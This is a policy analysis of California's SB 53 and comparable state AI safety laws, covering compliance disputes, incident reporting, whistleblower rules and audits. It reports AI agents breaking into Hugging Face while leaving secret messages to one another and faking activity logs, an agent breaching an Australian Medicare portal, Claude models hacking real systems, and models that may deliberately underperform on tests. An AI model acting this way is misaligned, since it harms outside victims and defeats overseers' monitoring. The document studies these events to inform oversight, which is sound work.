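The first public test of SB 53's duty to comply came in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework called for special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

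OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model report.

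Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

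The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public got no official answer. The documents made the complaint possible, since outsiders found the alleged discrepancy within days by comparing the framework with the model report. But they could not determine whether the model had the relevant kind of autonomy, because OpenAI held the best evidence.

More worryingly, OpenAI put the clarification in its report on the model in dispute. If a company can explain there what its framework means, it can avoid many violations by interpretation. Rewriting the framework first would at least require it to publish a justification. *The Conscience Fallacy*, a paper from November 2026, still cites the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI apparently had not replaced the wording it called ambiguous nine months earlier.

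### Whether enforceable promises get weaker

A developer that broke an ambitious promise used to risk only embarrassment, but under SB 53 it also risks a fine, and the easiest way to avoid one is to promise less. A company that runs tests every six weeks has violated its framework if it promised monthly tests, but probably not if it promised "regular" ones. The most careful companies are most at risk because they made the most specific promises before anyone could enforce them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice."

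One reply is that the law limits how far a company can retreat from ambitious commitments. The company must cover all ten topics, and if it materially weakens a commitment, it must publish the new text and explain why. Customers, employees and journalists may then object. The company also has little financial reason to retreat, because a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. But a fine that small may also fail to make a company keep its commitments.

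Zhu's study is the best evidence on whether frameworks are getting weaker. It traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks, recording whether each was kept, strengthened, weakened or removed, and whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly identify 64 percent of material changes, or 30 percent if a general mention of the affected commitment counts. They left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

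These figures probably overstate the decline somewhat. When a revision made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker. AI models did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the documents independently. The study also doesn't compare revisions before and after SB 53, so it can't show that the law caused any of the weakening. Companies had other reasons to revise their promises, including competition and a better understanding of which tests were useful.

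A company can also separate its legal promises from its ambitions. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The duty to comply presumably applies only to the framework, although the ban on misleading statements could still cover the policy. Zhu found that the framework's change log described four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the three earlier texts were no longer on the website that had hosted them, so readers could not check the changes Anthropic described.

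Anthropic has been more open about its voluntary policy than the law requires. Since version 2.2, it has published a copy of each revision with every change to the text marked. xAI, by contrast, published no account of any of the four revisions in Zhu's collection. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every changed commitment, since a company can explain why it changed its framework without making clear what changed. This amendment would impose little burden. It would not stop a company from promising less, but it would make it much easier to notice when one did.

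### Trade secrets and security

SB 53 allows a developer to redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Security redactions are easy to defend, since details of how a safeguard failed could help an attacker. But those details also show how well the safeguard worked. The developer initially decides what to remove, and SB 53 doesn't require it to send the full version to a state office. The attorney general might obtain a copy in a lawsuit. If the regulator received a confidential copy, it could check the redactions without making the details public.

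Trade secrets are more contentious because a company can call almost anything valuable. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI later argued that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial list of its sources. California answered that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The summary xAI posted names broad groups such as public internet data, which suggests a company can publish something without giving away much.

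### Free speech and compelled statements

xAI's other main argument threatens more laws. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, and that protection extends to companies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for disclosure laws.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
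|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | For commercial speech, such as statements tied to a sale | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case | For purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without undue burden; most laws survive |

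Companies used to expect courts to apply the most lenient test to laws requiring factual disclosures, but rulings have become less predictable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics." It suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

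The same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risks their services pose to children, because it made them give opinions about harmful content. Those assessments were for state officials, who had to keep them confidential. So keeping reports confidential may not protect a reporting requirement from a free-speech challenge.

In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from judgments in a case on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the state can, for now, require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court held that two other requirements were probably unconstitutional. One was to disclose emissions by suppliers and customers, which a company can often only estimate. The other was to assess how climate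 change might affect the company's business, which the court considered a set of predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

SB 53 has elements of both kinds. A model's release date and test results are facts about a company's own product. A description of the safety policy a company already follows resembles the disclosure that the court in *X Corp.* was willing to allow. But a catastrophic risk assessment is a prediction, and it often depends on what strangers might do with the model. California could reply that the company chooses its own thresholds and needn't endorse the state's opinion of AI. Still, the state chose the definition of catastrophic risk, and the likelihood of such a catastrophe is controversial, so the risk assessments are probably the part of SB 53 most open to challenge. The ban on misleading statements is safer, because the First Amendment gives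 little protection to misleading claims about a product.

xAI's case may clarify some of this. On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. Bernal found that the summaries were likely commercial speech, because they could help people compare AI models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled as of November 28, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

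The appeal is formally about whether to suspend one law on training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could also endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Two advocates who oppose the lawsuit told Transformer they expected California to win. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, although judges there could adopt its reasoning.

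Even if California won under intermediate scrutiny, companies could still argue that a particular disclosure went further than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect each disclosure to the product. For SB 53, that advice favors requiring the results of specific tests over a company's opinion of its catastrophic risk. Test results would also be easier for outside readers to check, but the state would have to choose the tests, which SB 53 leaves to developers.

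## Reporting incidents and protecting employees who speak up

An incident report describes a problem that occurred despite the testing covered in a developer's model report, and officials may need to read it long before it is safe to publish. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company through an unpatched software flaw. If the developer publishes the details, other attackers can use the flaw, but if it keeps quiet, other companies can't defend themselves. A confidential report lets officials warn the people at risk before the details become public. The California Legislature's enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) justifies secrecy on the ground that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident."

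Secrecy also prevents useful public discussion. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors then publicly discussed which missing details mattered most. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this discussion will make any further investigation much better. They want governments to protect companies' secrets but share information that the public and vulnerable companies can use.

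### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and most of the definition depends on someone being hurt. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury." Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would therefore not trigger a report under either heading if no one had yet been hurt.

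The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the natural reading is that the harm must be about that large. Officials would hardly need a report to learn of harm on that scale. Arnold and Llerena likewise object that the government would learn little new from a law limited to disasters.

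Only one kind of incident requires no injury or damage. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk."

These phrases exclude a model that tricks a customer or breaks into a stranger's network, because it has not deceived its developer, and a model that openly ignores an instruction, because it has not deceived anyone. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because developers would have a reason to run fewer tests for lying if they had to report every lie a model told in one. The exception is also narrow, since it does not cover tests that are not designed to elicit deception, such as a test of hacking skill. A model that deceives its developer during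 one of those could still cause a reportable incident.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. A developer has to report an incident only if it decides that the incident shows a greater danger of mass death or enormous damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need incident reports to make that kind of judgment. They would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or public believes about AI risk, such as unexpected behavior, a sign of advanced biological or hacking ability, or a security failure.

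The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. A broad definition can also cause trouble, because a small state office could miss the important cases if developers had to report every odd thing an agent did. Ziosi and colleagues count sorting incident information by urgency among California's early decisions.

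But a wider definition would add little work for developers, because the state laws require only a short report. Developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether they were using the model internally. Officials may not learn how the developer noticed the problem, how long it took to respond, or whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency ask for those details by rule and investigate when the answers are inadequate.

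### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

California gives developers much longer to report incidents than New York or Illinois does. IRMI, an insurance trade publisher, describes New York's rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes those in Illinois.

| Law | The clock starts when the developer | Report due within | Recipient | First yearly anonymized summary |
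|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one did | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2029 |

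When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. A developer that spends a month studying its logs could tell California that it had seen some puzzling behavior but had not yet discovered a critical safety incident. That argument would be weaker in New York or Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the period. But a report written within 72 hours is likely to contain mistakes. New York and California let developers amend their reports, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers file a minimal notice first and a fuller account once they have dealt with the problem.

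If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency, depending on the emergency, and does not have to be the office that receives the ordinary report.

The EU's code of practice gives signatories two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets no fixed number of days for reporting.

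California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Members of the public can submit reports too, but officials only have to review those from developers. Large frontier developers must also send each state summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule on its own in California, but needs the agency's agreement in New York and Illinois.

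California officials may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. National security officials would most want to see those summaries, because they may cover models more capable than any on the market. New York's office may share both kinds of document with other government bodies.

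### Whether the incidents of 2026 were reportable

Of the state laws, only California's was in force when AI agents began breaking into outside systems in 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

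Snow's conclusion is defensible but not obvious. Nobody was hurt, so the incident could qualify only as deception. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so the exception for tests of deception probably did not apply.

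The remaining requirement is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to satisfy. The damage was limited, but the incident was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which SB 53 lists among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and a public announcement did not meet that obligation.

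The Medicare case is easier to classify, and its outcome was worse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of old test and training runs. They emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10 through an inbox for public tips, and agency staff first saw the email the next day.

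OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Nobody was injured, and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. So SB 53 probably did not require a report, even though a private company's AI had broken into a foreign government's computer. If the incident had qualified and OpenAI discovered it on August 12, its report to California would have been due by August 27, or by August 15 under a 72-hour rule like New York's. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on September 10.

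Even a prompt report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify the victim, and foreign governments are not among the bodies to which California officials may forward a report. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its response. It also promised to help develop better ways of disclosing such incidents, but this promise is no substitute for a legal duty to tell the victim.

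Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that they happened during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

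On those facts, SB 53 did not require a report, because acting recklessly toward strangers does not count as deceiving the developer. The law may also not have covered every model involved, since Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below the compute threshold. If an incident did qualify, Anthropic had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

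| Question under SB 53 | OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Claude models, outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any known death or injury? | No | No | No |
| Did the model deceive its developer? | Apparently, by faking logs | No sign of it in published accounts | No concealment, according to Anthropic |
| Was it in a test designed to elicit deception? | No | No | No |
| Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk? | Arguable | Doubtful | Arguable |
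| Was a report due? | No, according to the state | Probably not | Probably not |

In each case the most important evidence came from inside the company. Anthropic's finding about concealment may well be right, but the Office of Emergency Services cannot demand the logs to check it. A developer that decides an incident does not qualify does not have to tell the state that it considered the question.

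European rules might have reached further. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. Under the EU's code of practice, a serious cyberattack can be reportable even if nobody was injured and the developer was not deceived. But the EU duties generally apply to models on the market, so it is unclear whether they would cover an agent running only inside OpenAI.

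*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which is regulated by SB 53 and had opposed it, asked the state in August to strengthen the law. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which it had allegedly lost control of its models. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which rest on laws much older than SB 53.

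AB 1, the California bill that would lower the compute threshold, would also change what companies report. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) says the bill would reduce the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk to a single death or serious injury. That change alone would have made little difference to the 2026 cases, in which nobody is known to have been hurt. The bill's separate requirement that companies disclose loss-of-control incidents would be more useful in cases like these.

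### What makes pilots report

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a reporting system for AI, and aviation is the usual model for one. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

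In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's analysts can call a pilot, controller or mechanic for more details before they remove anything that identifies the person. They send out warnings about hazards and add the anonymous reports to a public database. The system has received more than two million reports.

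The reporting system offers legal protection as well as secrecy. Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use these reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days and has had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots who make a mistake therefore have a self-interested reason to report it quickly.

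An AI developer has no comparable reason to report. Like NASA, California's Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone, but it may forward a report to other agencies, and SB 53 does not promise leniency. A candid account of an incident could help the attorney general prove that a developer broke its own safety framework, or draw the attention of the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating AI companies over safety incidents. The developer's lawyers will know this when they decide whether an ambiguous event meets the definition of an incident.

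Anonymity is also harder to provide. A report of one near miss among thousands of daily flights need not identify the crew, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone in the industry might recognize a description of an unusual failure. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while a developer's employees may face no more danger than anyone else. Most importantly, a pilot can report without asking the airline. Under SB 53, the company files the report, so an engineer's concern must first pass the company's own review.

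A legislature could still borrow the waiver by excusing an inadvertent breach of a safety framework if the developer promptly reported a near miss to an office with no enforcement powers. The waiver should not cover break-ins like the one at Services Australia, which harmed an outsider. Similarly, airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately, and aviation's confidential reporting system is mainly for events that ended safely. SB 53 includes a version of the duty to report accidents but almost nothing for near misses.

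### Who can safely blow the whistle

At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Employees are most likely to know. Since the state cannot inspect a developer's records at will, it depends on employees to reveal incidents that the company has misclassified or hidden.

SB 53 protects "covered employees," those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." They may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger can come from any of the developer's foundation models, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so in this respect the whistleblower rules are broader than the duty to report incidents.

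The statute protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered job who has authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month on any investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

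An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees, who seldom have written proof of an employer's motives. A court can also award attorney's fees and order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

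The main criticism of SB 53 is that it leaves out some people who work on AI risk. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. SB 53 refers only to employees whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents.

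A California Legislature analysis describes the bill's protections as "enhanced." The best defense of SB 53 is that these protections add to the state's general whistleblower law, which already protects employees who report a violation of a statute. SB 53 expressly preserves those existing rights for workers its own protections don't cover. For example, an engineer who maintains the computers used for training could still report that the company had filed a false document.

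But this defense fails where protection matters most. Suppose the same engineer learns that a new model can help design a pathogen, and that the company has fully complied with its weak safety framework. The engineer may have a danger to report but no violation. SB 53 protects a member of the safety team who reports that danger to the attorney general, while the engineer has much less protection for making the same report.

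Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee and protects the same kinds of disclosure. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and opens the attorney general's workplace hotline to covered employees. The remedy is less clear than California's because, according to Morrison Foerster, the act disclaims any private right of action. A fired employee might have to rely on the general Illinois Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as a violation of law.

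New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. However, New York's general labor law protects workers in any job who report a substantial and specific public danger, including former employees and many independent contractors. An ordinary engineer at an AI company may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

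In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with support from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could complain to the Department of Labor, take the case to federal court if the department was slow, and win reinstatement and double their lost pay. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

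In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened its own channel for anonymous reports of suspected AI Act violations. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such violations, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. An engineer in California can send the AI Office a tip, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which would be of little help if the engineer were fired there.

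## Checks by auditors and government testers

Incident reports and most whistleblower tips depend on someone inside the company deciding to speak. An outside check avoids that dependence because the person examining the company's records or model works for someone else. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the main thing Illinois added to the self-reported disclosures that earlier laws generally rely on.

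### What an outside check can establish

An outsider can ask whether a developer followed its safety framework, whether the framework is good enough, and whether the model is safe. A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the others. A developer could keep every promise in a weak framework and still release a dangerous model. It could also skip a test it had promised to run, even though the model it releases is harmless.

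*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or a company. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes this kind of auditing. The table applies the distinction to the three questions.

| Question | Access the checker needs | What current methods can tell |
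|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its plan? | Unredacted documents, test records, staff interviews | Usually a clear answer, if the promise was specific |
| Is the plan adequate? | The same, plus the company's risk assessments and knowledge of other developers' practices | An expert opinion, since developers and auditors have no agreed standard |
| Is the model safe? | The model, including versions without safeguards, and the internal systems it runs on | That some dangers exist, but not that none do |

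Checking whether a company followed its plan is closest to ordinary auditing. If a developer promised to run a certain test before each release, an auditor can ask for the dated results and interview the people who ran it. Vague promises are harder to check. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read OpenAI's internal evidence on the model's autonomy but would still have had to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the framework meant.

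An auditor needs something to compare a plan with to judge whether it is adequate. Auditors can check whether a developer's filters block as many dangerous requests as the developer promised in its framework, but there is no accepted standard for how many is enough. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing requires meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to meet them. Until those exist, an auditor who has worked with several developers can at least identify one whose safety practices are weaker than the others'.

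The hardest question is whether the model is safe. Testers who get a model to help design a weapon have proved that it can, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because they may have tried the wrong approach or the model may have recognized the test. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable models will be more likely to deliberately do badly on tests. Even a sound result can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it.

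Most outside assessments still use only public information and public products. Developers who give assessors more access usually do so through private contracts, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. Outsiders with access to internal records have found serious problems that public documents did not show, such as the faked activity logs in the Hugging Face case.

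Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company trains its models, allocates its computing power and makes safety decisions. They want audits to cover the whole company, partly because a model can do harm without being released. They suggest protecting secrets by having a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or by having an AI system summarize it for them.

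### Illinois's audit duty

OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's act, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, the act passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

The engrossed text of the bill, which the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage, sets out the audit duty in detail. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the enacted version in nearly the same terms.

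Each large frontier developer chooses and hires its own auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

The auditor then examines whether the developer complied with its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied," describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Illinois does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is good enough or whether the model is safe.

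It is less clear whether the audit covers incident reporting. The engrossed text limits the audit to the requirements of "this Section," which deals with frameworks, model reports and statements about them. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. Both Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor could examine how the developer's framework handles incidents but might not have to check whether the developer told the state about them.

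The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. These restrictions make sense for details that could help a thief, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to document a violation. The text does not expressly mention interviewing staff or running the model.

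The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the engrossed text lets the developer keep its redactions even then. The text also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

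The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the duty to have a safety framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will have little conduct to examine under that part of the law. The engrossed text sets no deadline for finishing an audit. According to Levi and colleagues, the act's fines also apply to a developer that fails to get the audit.

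### The White House accord and California's AB 1

The largest American developers may have auditors before Illinois requires them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding," and its text acknowledged that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense.

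The accord gave no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed on some in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

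The auditors are therefore supposed to be in place a month before the standards they will apply. They could use that month to press for stronger standards, but auditors who help write a company's standards will later be judging their own work. The accord sets no date for finishing the audits, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The accord's main advantage is speed, since its auditors are due a year before Illinois's.

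California is considering a more intrusive check. AB 1, the bill that would lower the compute threshold, would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could qualify. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.

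| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | California AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary pledge | Bill introduced in December 2026 |
| Who chooses the checker | The developer | The company | The state |
| What the checker does | Yearly audit of compliance | Assesses whether internal controls work | Oversees the developer from inside |
| When it starts | January 2028 | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Only if enacted |
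| If the company refuses | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No legal penalty | Penalties under the bill |

Mowshowitz, who endorses AB 1 but expects its sponsors to fix some technical problems, reports that the speaker of the California Assembly is a co-author and the state attorney general is a co-sponsor. However, Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the state's proposed AI testing requirements.

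The engrossed text of Illinois's law also lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, if the state agency has approved it and it requires substantially equivalent audits. The White House accord has no requirements, so it would not seem to qualify.

### When the audited company pays

An auditor that depends on a company to renew its contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but it lets them switch to a more lenient auditor for the next audit. The text also doesn't stop a developer from interviewing several auditors and picking the most lenient, or require a waiting period before an auditor's employee can take a job at the developer. There are so few frontier developers that losing even one client could seriously hurt a firm that specializes in auditing them.

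The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of hiring auditors, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and measured emissions. It had more safeguards than Illinois's law does. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

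Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes at once:

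- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

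Under the old system, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings varied. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely shut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it unless its pollution was many times the limit. More accurate reports changed behavior mainly at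 plants the regulator was likely to punish.

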